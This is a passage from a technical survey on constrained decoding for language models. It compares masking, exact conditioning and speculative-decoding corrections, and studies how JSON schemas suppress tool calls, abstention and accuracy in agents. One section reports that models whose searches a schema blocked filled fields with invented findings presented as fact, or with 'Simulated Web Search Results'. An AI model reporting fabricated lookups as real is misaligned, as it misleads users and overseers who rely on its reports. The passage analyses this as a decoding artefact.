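Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp in a form closer to rejection sampling. The model writes without a mask, and the decoder removes each invalid output from the distribution. The first valid output is then an exact sample. But the decoder finds errors one at a time, so when most continuations are errors, it is hardly faster than plain rejection. In one test, they asked Mistral-7B for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, with a limit of 2,000 model calls. ASAp returned only the words "History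 of Intelligence", while masking produced a full paragraph with phrases such as "investiging computionl modeles".

Their own method, AprAD, backs up only part of the way after an error, using the acceptance test from speculative decoding to decide how much text to keep. This gives up exactness for speed. They tested it on a toy model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When every string starting with A except `AAC` was an error, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution was 0.384 for masking, 0.154 for AprAD and 0.001 for ASAp. When four of the 27 strings were valid, ASAp needed 3.6 model calls per token of output and AprAD needed 2.1.

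When ASAp is used with a mask, its samples can move further from the exact distribution before they move closer. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 of its SQLite samples were further from that distribution than samples drawn with the mask alone. This can happen because lowering the estimate for a prefix the decoder has tried shifts probability to prefixes it hasn't tried, whose estimates are still 1.

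Dang and colleagues estimate h before generation starts, using a simpler model in place of the language model. They train a hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed set of hidden states and emits a token from each, to imitate the language model's text. They also convert the schema into a finite automaton. They multiply the two to get a model whose chance of finishing validly they can compute exactly, by summing backwards from the end. At each step, the decoder blends this model's next-token probabilities with the language model's. Because the hidden Markov model only roughly imitates the language model, they use sequential Monte Carlo to correct the remaining error.

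Dang and colleagues' main test used xLAM, a set of user requests that each need a function call. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1,000 of them, and a call counted as correct only if the function and its arguments matched a reference answer. In JSON format, the method scored 70.5% with four particles, while masked particles scored 69.7% with sixteen. Part of this gain came from finishing within the token limit. The method also blocks tokens that would leave too little room to finish, so all of its outputs were valid, whereas about 5% of the masked outputs broke the format.

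The slowdown was between 3.1 and 10.2 times, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, compared with 1.08 times for masking. Training takes a few GPU hours and is done once per language model. With a single particle, the method can do worse than masking, because nothing corrects the hidden Markov model's mistakes. On text-to-SQL, it scored 56.2% with one particle, against 59.8% for masking. With eight particles, it scored 69.1%, against 67.2% for masking.

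SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, estimates h from information that the masking software already has. For a given grammar, they sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and run each one through the parser. At every token they record the position in the grammar, any half-finished word, and the token itself, and label the record by whether the whole output was valid. Training a small classifier to predict this label takes at most five minutes. During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of the classifier's prediction to each permitted token's score.

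They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on fourteen grammars for short formulas about binary numbers. Averaging their results over the grammars gives:

| Decoder | KL divergence from exact (nats) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

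The two full versions came four to five times closer to the exact distribution than masking did. Every version took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, and logistic regression took less time, probably because it avoids choices that force long completions. ASAp took more than five times as long as masking on these grammars and up to 20 times as long on others. On an unsimplified SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output. In smaller timing comparisons, MCMC took between 2.4 and 20 times as long as SHIM.

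SHIM has no weights to correct its estimates, so errors in them directly affect the output. On most of four text-to-SQL queries, its full versions came closer than masking to the exact conditional distribution, but on the only query that joined two tables they were further away (0.375 and 0.431, against 0.251 for masking). The classifier also needs valid examples to learn from, and for a format like the SQLite scripts, 1,000 unconstrained outputs would contain about four. Because its inputs describe the grammar but not the prompt, a classifier fitted on one set of requests could misestimate h on another.

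### Exact sampling with speculative decoding

Speculative decoding with a mask still samples from the masked distribution because the large model's acceptance test uses the masked probabilities. Nie and colleagues showed that multiplying those probabilities by h and rescaling them before the test makes the output follow the exact conditional distribution. However, h is difficult to obtain for every candidate token.

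When a format has few valid outputs, h is straightforward to compute. They arranged the valid strings in a tree of tokens, took the model's probabilities at each branch, and worked backwards from the ends to compute h at every node. For the agent with two actions, this means scoring `send_draft` at 0.03 and `ask_user` at 0.40, then dividing each by their sum, 0.43. An agent would have to repeat this for every decision because h changes with the prompt, but a short list of actions requires little computation.

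They tested the correction with Qwen3-8B and a real proposal model on four JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings. The average total variation distance from the exact distribution fell from 0.350 to 0.017, while speed fell from 91.7 to 81.1 tokens per second. In the format for reporting a status, Qwen3-8B gave "error" 8.8% of the time under exact conditioning, 26.8% with the masked decoder and 7.9% with the corrected one.

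Formats with free text or unlimited nesting need an estimate of h instead, and a small error can matter a great deal. If the estimate is off by at most δ and the average h over the permitted tokens is h̄, Nie and colleagues show that the total variation distance at that step is at most

```
δ / (h̄ − δ)
```

One of their JSON formats had an average h of 0.066, so an error of only 0.03 would allow a distance of up to 0.83.

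Of their estimates, the one that takes the least compute looks one token ahead. For each candidate token, it adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would be permitted next, using the model's current probabilities instead of running the model again. With a toy model, this reduced the distance on balanced brackets from 0.418 to 0.359. It increased the distance on three of four JSON formats, because one token in those formats can completely change what the model would write next. Trying out eight completions for each candidate reduced the bracket distance to 0.018, but took about 86 runs of the model per token.

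They also ran a correction on ordinary JSON schemas, some with free text. Running the large model again for the four most likely candidates at each position reduced speed from 87.1 to 60.9 tokens per second, which was still faster than the 33.8 tokens per second of decoding without speculation. It is unknown whether the outputs came closer to the exact distribution, because nobody could compute that distribution.

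### Whether a closer distribution gives better answers

Exact conditioning preserves the model's preferences among valid outputs, even when those preferences are bad. Loula and colleagues found that correcting the weights often improved accuracy modestly and never significantly reduced it. Later results are less consistent.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) compared several decoders on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were translating English into gloss (a written notation for sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and extracting names from sentences. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and F1 combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many correct answers it missed. Higher is better for both.

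| Decoder | Gloss (BLEU) | Abstracts (F1) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, masked | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| Beam search, masked | 0.380 | 0.386 | 0.586 |
| Best of ten samples | 0.346 | 0.430 | 0.488 |
| Importance sampling | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.236 | not tested | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |

Sequential Monte Carlo scored well below greedy decoding on gloss and well above it on names. But these results don't cleanly test whether sampling closer to the exact conditional distribution helps, because Tuccio and colleagues changed the target distribution by adding penalties for suspected mistakes, such as a gloss word that matched nothing in the English sentence. A badly chosen penalty could lower the score even if the sampling worked perfectly. They also used a very small model and only ten particles.

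A fairer test of the weights compares importance sampling with the best of ten samples. Both methods used the same ten masked samples and the same extra score, which measured how well the model could reconstruct the input from the output, but only importance sampling applied the weights that undo the mask. The weights improved results on abstracts and names but worsened them on gloss.

One gloss example shows why high probability can be a poor guide to translation quality. Greedy decoding started with `THE`, which had a probability of 0.82, and the grammar then forced it to finish the word as `THEREFORE-DESC`. The rest of the sentence was mostly right, and the output scored 57 on a BLEU scale of 0 to 100. Beam search avoided this error but replaced three content words with a generic `X`. Its output scored 11, although the model assigned it almost as high a probability per token as the correct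 translation.

GrammarRL instead changes the model by training it on its own masked outputs. The training rewards outputs to which a frozen copy of the model assigns high probability and those from which the copy could reconstruct the input. Afterwards, plain greedy decoding is enough. The trained model did better than greedy decoding of the original model on all three tasks, but this is not evidence for exact conditioning, because the training changes P. Each new grammar also requires new training, which took 5 to 18 hours on one GPU.

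None of these researchers tested their method on an agent that makes a series of decisions and deals with the results. Dang and colleagues came closest by testing function calls, but each test was a single call with one correct answer, and no software ran it. In Loula and colleagues' planning task, the model writes down a goal rather than choosing an action. Nie and colleagues measured how often a model picked each option from a short list, and the tripling of "error" shows that the decoder alone can change such a choice substantially. Their test had no task that made one status correct, so it can't show whether the corrected frequencies would lead to better decisions.

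## What happens when the format leaves out declining or calling a tool

Suppose an agent that handles expense claims receives one with an unclear receipt. Without format constraints, the model would ask for clarification with probability 0.80, approve the claim with probability 0.15 and reject it with probability 0.05. The developer's schema permits only `approve` and `reject`, each a single token.

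| Output | Model alone | Local masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification (not in the schema) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| `approve` | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| `reject` | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Masking removes the omitted option's 0.80 probability and divides the other two probabilities by 0.20. Exact conditioning gives the same result because either permitted token completes a valid output. Under both methods, sampling approves the claim 75% of the time, and greedy decoding approves it every time.

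Better sampling can't help here, because it only corrects the odds between valid answers, and those are already right at three approvals to one rejection. The total change from the model's own distribution is −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats, all of it unavoidable under this schema. Rejection sampling would discard four out of five outputs on average, all of them requests for clarification, and the log would still show 75% approval. A different model that assigned no probability to asking for clarification, 0.75 to approval and 0.25 to rejection would produce the same log.

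A format can also rule out an action that nobody thought of as an option. A tool call is text in its own format, so a schema for the model's reply may exclude every tool call without mentioning tools.

### When a reply schema blocks tool calls

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced a case they first noticed in a production agent. The agent stopped looking things up when it had to answer in a JSON schema, although the model, prompt and tool definitions had not changed.

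They reproduced the problem with six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) of 20 to 397 billion parameters, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini for comparison. The system prompt told the model to search the web for a buyer's background, query a knowledge base for product standards, and then write an analysis. The user's message was an inquiry from a US importer about 2,000 reels of LED lights. The schema had four fields: the buyer's background, the product, recommendations and key findings.

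With only the tools enabled, every model called a tool in every round. With only the schema enabled, the models nearly always produced valid JSON, so they could handle each feature separately. When both were enabled, the open-weight models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still called one in every round.

Each model had only five rounds per condition, all with the same prompt. This is weak evidence about any single model, since one that called a tool 20% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no calls in five rounds. But all six open-weight models gave the same result, and one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also made no calls in more than 200 further queries about other companies and markets.

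Li and colleagues found the cause by tracing the schema through the source code of SGLang, one of the two inference engines they used. SGLang passes the schema to XGrammar, which computes a mask for each token. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with `<`. The researchers checked the mask at the start of the output, at a field name and at a value, and it blocked `<` at all three.

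The paper's conclusion that `<` can never occur in valid JSON is too strong, because a quoted string may contain one. But a tag inside a string is part of a field's text, not a tool call, and the schema allows tags nowhere else. The inspection also covered only Qwen's tool-call format. The same explanation probably holds for GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super, which also stopped calling tools, but nobody has checked their tokens.

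The obvious fixes all failed:

- Instructions in the system prompt or the user's message to use a tool left tool use at 0%, and so did the API setting that requires a tool call.
- Simpler schemas made no difference. Tool use was 0% with one to three fields and with more than twenty.
- Further training didn't help either, whether it used 200 examples of mandatory tool use, 6,000 examples of a broader kind, or reinforcement learning.

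A mask explains why training failed. Training changes the scores that the model gives to tokens, but the decoder applies the mask after the model has computed them, so a tool-call tag ends up with a probability of zero even if the model gave it 0.99.

The decoder made searching impossible, but the models still had to put something in the fields. GPT-OSS-20B mostly returned empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled in the buyer's background with the words "Simulated Web Search Results". Other outputs set `need_search` to `true`, with no search, or presented invented findings as fact. A reader who saw only these outputs might wrongly conclude that the model was lazy or dishonest.

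Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritize satisfying a schema over taking an action, which they call constraint priority inversion. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment gives it little support. The models always called a tool when given the same prompt without a schema. Unless the engine adds the schema to the prompt, the model's probabilities for the first token before masking were also the same, and the mask alone accounts for the difference. At one point they take the matching results from SGLang and a second engine, vLLM, as evidence that the model is the cause. But both engines used XGrammar for their masks, so the shared mask would also produce matching results.

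The remedy that worked was to run the model twice. In the first pass, the model has its tools but no schema. The software then adds the results to the context for a second pass, in which the model has the schema but no tools. Tool use rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and every final answer was valid JSON. This approach requires an extra model call and sends much of the context twice. Because the second pass has no tools, a model that discovers a gap while filling in the schema can no longer go back and search.

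Tools and schemas don't have to conflict. An engine could use a grammar that accepts either a tool call or a JSON reply, and Li and colleagues think something like this may explain why GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected. Anthropic's documentation says its JSON outputs and strict tool use work together, so Claude can call tools with valid arguments and return a reply that matches a schema. The result therefore concerns how particular software combines the two features, and a developer can test for a conflict by running the same request with and without the schema.

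### When the schema still allows the model to decline

Abstention means declining to call any tool or to pick any offered option. A model cannot abstain if the schema has no way to express it, so there is no abstention to measure. It is harder to predict whether models abstain less under a mask that still permits abstention.

Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on a router, a model that reads a request and picks the tool to handle it. (This is a different Lee from the author of *(G)I-DLE*.) The test used 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark of tool choice. Each request appeared twice, once with ten candidate tools that included a suitable one and once with ten that didn't. The prompt told the model to answer "None" when no tool applied.

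A mask over a list of names does two jobs. It limits which tokens the model can write, and it ends the answer once a name is complete. Comparing runs with and without a mask lumps these together, so Janghoon Lee used three conditions with exactly the same prompt:

- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens, with no constraint.
- **Short:** a stop rule ended the answer at the first line break, with no mask.
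- **Masked:** the stop rule applied, and the mask permitted only the ten tool names and `None`.

The models were Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each ran on English requests and on Korean translations of them, while the tool names and instructions stayed in English. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and language | Tool selection: free | Short | Masked | Abstention: free | Short | Masked |
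|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B English | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.6B Korean | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B English | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.7B Korean | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 4B English | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B Korean | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

Abstention accuracy fell clearly from the free to the masked condition in four of the six rows and barely changed in the other two. The largest drop was 29.5 points, for the smallest model in English. Tool selection accuracy rose in every row. Averaged over all rows and both kinds of request, accuracy rose by 7.7 points. A developer who looked only at this overall score would have counted the mask as an improvement, but whether it is one depends on how much harm an unnecessary tool call does.

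The smallest model's Korean results show why the middle condition is useful. The stop rule cut abstention accuracy by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown a change of half a point and suggested that the constraint did nothing. In English, the stop rule cut the same model's accuracy by 6.0 points, and the mask cut it by another 23.5.

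The stop rule can also help. With the stop rule alone, the 4B model's tool-selection accuracy in English rose from 12.9% to 66.6%. Without it, the model tended to name several tools in one answer, which counted as wrong.

The mask turned 698 answers that were wrong in the short condition into correct abstentions, counting each of five repeated runs separately. In 545 of these cases, the short answer had contained neither a tool name nor "None". None of the 698 short answers was a correct decision that the scoring had rejected because of word order. Janghoon Lee concludes that the mask mainly makes unreadable output readable and does not improve the model's judgment.

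This describes about four fifths of the repairs. In the other 153, the model had given a readable wrong answer and the mask changed it to a right one. The accuracies in the table also imply that the mask changed about 1,180 correct abstentions to wrong answers, which is more than it repaired.

The benefit of the repairs depends on the scoring, which counted an unreadable answer as wrong. A real router looking for a tool name in such an answer would have found none and probably called nothing, which was the right outcome, though it might instead have raised an error or retried. If an agent takes no action when output is unreadable, many of the 545 repairs would change its log but not what it does.

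### Why permitting "None" may not be enough

A schema that lists `None` as an option can still make a model abstain less often, because it accepts only that exact string and blocks other ways of declining. Suppose a model with no suitable tool writes "The answer is None" with probability 0.60, writes `None` straight away with probability 0.10, and names a tool with probability 0.30. Without a mask, it abstains 70% of the time. A mask that enforces the schema blocks the word "The" and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the model abstains 0.10 / 0.40, or 25% of the time. Conditioning exactly on valid outputs gives the same 25%, because the full sentence isn't a valid output.

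Janghoon Lee didn't test this explanation directly, but measured how much probability the mask removed at the first token (one minus the feasible mass). The median ranged from 0.37 for the 4B model in English to 0.77 for the 0.6B model in Korean. For the two larger models, the mask was more likely to break a correct abstention when it removed more probability, but there was no reliable link for the smallest model.

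The removed probability can't be the whole explanation, though. The mask removed more of it for Korean requests than for English ones, so Janghoon Lee predicted, before collecting the data, that the models would lose more abstentions in Korean. But among requests that a model had handled correctly in both languages, the 0.6B and 4B models lost more abstentions in English, and the 1.7B model showed no clear difference.

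The mask also seems to make some models more likely to name a tool. When no tool was suitable, the share of answers that named one was 17 to 24 percentage points higher with the mask than without it for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. For the 4B model, the share was lower with the mask.

These numbers may not hold for a deployed agent. The models were small, and all the results came from one inference engine with one kind of mask. The prompts for requests without a suitable tool, unlike the other prompts, included two worked examples answered "None", which probably raised abstention accuracy in every condition.

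The most important limitation is that the models continued raw text, without the chat template that deployed models normally receive to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In a smaller comparison without masks, the template reduced the 0.6B model's unreadable answers in English from 48.5% to 1.8%, which would leave far fewer for a mask to fix. But in every model and both languages, the template also increased the first-token probability that the mask would remove, with the median reaching 1.00 for the 1.7B model. The mask could therefore help a chat model less and harm it more, though this comparison didn't test accuracy with the mask on.

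### Other models and benchmarks

In another test on MetaTool, a mask raised abstention accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. The test comes from *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about tool names. Small models often call plausible-sounding tools that don't exist, and the researchers suspected that the real tools had names unlike those the models had seen in training.

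The PA-Tool method gives each tool a name that the model tends to produce. The model reads the tool's description and proposes 32 names. The software then picks the name that is nearly the same as the most others, measured by how many characters would have to change. For example, `Figlet`, a tool that draws text in decorative fonts, became `ascii_converter`. The method needs no training, and the software can translate the new names back before it runs anything.

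They also tested a JSON schema that permitted only the listed tools and `None`. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when no suitable tool was available:

| Model | Original names | PA-Tool names | Original names, masked | PA-Tool names, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 | 86.2 | 60.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 43.6 | 60.6 | 72.3 | 65.5 |
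| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.5 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.3 |

With the original names, the mask lowered Qwen2.5-3B's abstention accuracy by 22.7 points and raised Llama 3.2-3B's by 28.7. Lee and colleagues suggest that a list of tools biases a model toward naming one even when none fits. That may be true of Qwen2.5-3B, which also became much better at picking a tool when a suitable one existed. The Qwen3 models showed the same trade-off. But this bias doesn't explain why both Llama models abstained more accurately under the mask.

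Starting accuracy predicts the mask's effect better than the type of mistake does. The model that abstained best without a mask lost the most accuracy with one, and the model that abstained worst gained the most. Janghoon Lee found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis of sixteen models. For each extra point of abstention accuracy in the short condition, the mask's effect was about 0.6 points less favorable. Whether a model's mistakes had been unreadable or readable but wrong made no detectable difference. This weakens the repair account, because a model that makes more mistakes of any kind has more room to improve.

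Without the mask, PA-Tool's names raised abstention accuracy for all four models, possibly because clearer names make it easier to recognize that no tool fits. With the mask, the names raised accuracy for both Qwen models, left it unchanged for Llama 3.1-8B and lowered it for Llama 3.2-3B. The researchers compared only masked and unmasked answers, so their figures can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of a shorter answer.

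Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested schemas on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. Each run used 40 requests that needed a call and 40 for which the available function was irrelevant. Verma repeated the run with five random seeds.

| Model | Valid format, without → with schema | Correct call, without → with schema | Correct abstention |
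|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |

The schema changed nothing for the two models that already wrote valid calls. For Qwen3-8B, it raised valid calls by 15.5 points but correct calls by only 5.5. Verma thinks that in the extra correct cases, the model had already chosen the right call but written it in a form the checker couldn't read.

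The last column has only one figure per model, so we can't tell from it how the schema affected abstention. The figures still show that call accuracy is a poor guide to abstention. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B differed by one point in correct calls, but Mistral-7B called an irrelevant function more than half the time.

Verma excluded a fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, because the checker couldn't read the format in which it writes tool calls. The model scored 10.5% on correct calls and 97.5% on abstention, because whenever the checker failed to find a call, it recorded that the model had declined. Janghoon Lee's scoring did the opposite and counted unreadable answers as failures to abstain. The same unreadable output can therefore make a model look very cautious in one benchmark and careless in the other. Enforcing a format removes unreadable output, so it would appear to reduce caution in the first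 benchmark and increase it in the second.

### Giving the model a way to decline

Current APIs keep one kind of declining, the refusal, outside the schema. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field, so code has to check that this field is empty and that `finish_reason` doesn't indicate an interruption before relying on the reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a response that has a `stop_reason` of `refusal` alongside its content, and the example code resets the conversation when it finds one. An agent log that stores only the parsed JSON would omit both signals.

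These channels are for refusals on safety grounds, and how reliably models use them for harmful requests is a separate question. The agent with the unclear receipt has no safety objection. It lacks information, and neither company describes its refusal signal as a way to ask for more. The developer has to put that option in the schema, for example like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
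    "action": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["approve", "reject", "ask_for_clarification"]
    },
    "question": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
  },
  "required": ["action", "question"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If the model's probabilities carried over unchanged, it would now ask for clarification 80% of the time. But they may change, because a model that would otherwise have written "Could you send a clearer receipt?" has to begin with a brace and then choose a label, and it may give the label less probability than it gave the question. Describing the option in the prompt can help, but it also changes the probabilities of the other two answers.

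For tool calls, the `auto` setting lets the model reply in text, as long as no schema restricts the reply. A developer who needs to force a tool call can add a tool such as `ask_user` or `no_action`, so that declining is a valid call. Janghoon Lee's results suggest that models may choose such an option less often than they would decline in free text. To check this, a developer can run requests for which declining is correct, with and without the constraint, and count tool calls, explicit abstentions, refusals and unreadable replies separately.

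## Whether the loss comes from asking for a format or enforcing it

Comparing an agent's answers with and without a format shows the combined effect of asking for the format and enforcing it. Separating the two effects requires running the same questions three ways: in free form, with a prompt that asks for the format, and with that same prompt plus the mask. Most researchers who have tried this measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and they disagree about which step lowers it.

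### The first comparison and its critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raised this question by comparing four ways of getting answers from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. From loosest to strictest, they were ordinary language; ordinary language converted to a format in a second step; an instruction to use JSON, XML or YAML; and JSON mode. On three reasoning tasks, stricter methods generally gave lower accuracy. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes scored highest, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

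The losses varied widely with the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when told only to answer in JSON and 23.4% when the prompt also specified the fields. Much of that drop probably came from unreadable output, since parsing failed on 60% of its JSON answers to these problems. But GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 74.7% to 49.3% with almost no parsing failures.

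Will Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that sells structured generation software, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for the different methods were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but named no tool, listed no fields and never mentioned JSON. Kurt also objected to Tam and colleagues' use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each response. On the same set of recorded responses, changing the parser moved accuracy by up to 26 points, from 35% with a strict text pattern to 61% with a more flexible one. Parsing with Claude gave 57%.

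Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with new prompts and found small gains from structured output: 77% to 78% on GSM8K, 73% to 77% on joining the last letters of four names, and 41% to 44% on tracking swapped objects. Both last-letter figures came from the same JSON prompt, so the difference between them shows the effect of enforcing the format but not of asking for it. That gain was about six more correct answers out of 150.

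An independent rerun on Gemini 1.5 Flash gave intermediate results. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, traced a very large loss to Google's software, which sorted the fields alphabetically and so put the answer before the reasoning. With that fixed, free-form answers, requested JSON and an enforced schema all scored between 93% and 94% on GSM8K. On the swapped-objects task, free-form answers scored 97.2%, requested JSON 92.3% and the enforced schema 86.2%. With three worked examples in the prompt, however, asking for JSON raised the score from 92.7% to 98.4%, while the enforced schema scored 85.0%. Castillo put the schema in the prompt for one JSON condition and in the model's settings for the other, so the gap between them combines the effects of masking and a change of prompt.

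### Keeping the prompt fixed

In *The Format Tax*, Ivan Yee Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) kept the prompt the same and turned the mask on or off. They tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Each format had a place for reasoning before the answer, and a correct answer counted even if the model broke the format.

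Among the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Enforcing the format by masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form output.

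The losses were somewhat larger for JSON, the format most relevant to agents. Averaging the published results over the three tasks gives these changes in percentage points:

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change when asked for JSON | Further change when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −8.3 | −3.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −5.3 | −3.7 |
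| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −5.9 | −1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.9 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +4.7 | −3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +1.9 | +2.4 |

Every open-weight model lost accuracy at both steps. The three newer commercial models lost no accuracy when asked for JSON, but three models are too few to show that commercial models in general avoid this loss.

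Outside JSON, enforcement could still cause large losses. On mathematics in XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points when asked for the format and 59.4 points when the mask enforced it. Under the mask, it wrote short placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. With the same prompt and mask, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

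They also had an AI judge rate open-ended writing. Asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX, with no mask, lowered its quality score from 51.5 to 37.8. After the researchers stripped out the markup, the score was still 10.1 points below the free-form one, so the drop probably wasn't only due to the judge penalizing the markup.

### How many answers would have changed anyway

An average can hide changes in individual answers, so Lee and colleagues also counted flips, meaning questions that a model got right in free form and wrong in a format. Of the answers that were correct in free form, 24.1% flipped without masking and 25.9% flipped with it. The formats did not cause all of these flips. Each model answered each question once per condition at a temperature of 1.0, so some answers would have changed if the researchers had run the free-form condition twice.

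They report no such repeat, but we can work out what it could have produced. Let p be a model's chance of getting a particular question right. Among the questions it gets right in one run, the expected share it gets wrong in the next is

```
average of p × (1 − p)  /  average of p
```

At an average accuracy of 61.5%, chance alone could produce a flip rate anywhere from 0, if the model always gets the same questions right, to 38.5%, if it has the same 61.5% chance on every question. Both observed rates fall within that range, so chance could explain them, but it wouldn't explain the fall in average accuracy.

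Some answers also flipped from wrong to right, which suggests that chance played a large part. The 24.1% flip rate alone would have lowered accuracy by 14.8 points from 61.5%. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, so wrong answers that became right must have added back about 10.6 points (assuming both figures cover the same answers). Some of those gains may be real benefits of the format, but repeated sampling would produce changes in both directions even if the format had no effect.

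The two similar flip rates are also little help in estimating how many answers the mask changed, because each rate compares a formatted run with the free-form run. The masked and unmasked outputs could disagree on many questions and still have nearly the same flip rate.

### The opposite result

Verma ran the three conditions on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds, and found that enforcement did most of the damage:

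| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change when asked for JSON | Further change when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | −3.4 | −25.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | +4.2 | −1.2 |

The result for gpt-oss-20b under the mask was noisier than the others. In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free form because its thinking mode was on and it reached the token limit before answering. Until Verma noticed the error, the experiment appeared to show a 27-point format effect.

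Verma and *The Format Tax* disagree partly because they average over different things. In the latter's JSON results on mathematics, the open-weight models lost an average of 6.6 points from the request and 4.3 from enforcement. SmolLM3 alone lost 10.9 points from enforcement. Most of Verma's average loss from enforcement comes from Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two models lost an average of 2.8 points.

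The effect of asking for a format is harder to reconcile. Both experiments tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where it lost 9.1 points when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON but gained 4.2 when Verma did, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The problems in MATH-500 are harder than those in GSM8K, and the prompts also differed. Lee and colleagues supplied the grammar, worked examples or both, while Verma's chapter on the experiment doesn't include the prompt or the schema.

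Scoring errors could also account for several points of the loss. Lee and colleagues first graded MATH-500 with fixed rules and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. The rules missed correct answers wrapped in markup, and using an AI judge reduced the measured loss to 6.6 points. Asking for JSON can also appear to help if a rule misses correct answers in loose prose. Elsewhere in the book, Verma shows that three extraction rules gave the same free-form GSM8K answers from Qwen3-8B scores ranging from 54.6% to 90.4%.

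Verma's 25.3-point loss may depend on the particular prompt, schema or decoding software as much as on the model, because Kurt tested the preceding Llama model on GSM8K and saw no loss from structure. Together with GPT-5.4 nano's collapse in XML, Verma's result suggests that enforcement usually lowers scores by a few points but can lower them far more with some combinations of these factors. A developer can't predict the size of the loss from an average over other models.

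### The most that a mask can change

There is a limit to the enforcement effect, which follows from how masking works. Suppose two decoders, one masked and one not, start from the same prompt and share their random draws. As long as the unmasked decoder draws permitted tokens, both write the same text. They part only when it draws a token that the mask forbids, at which point its output becomes invalid. The mask can therefore change at most this share of outputs:

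```
1 − P(valid)
```

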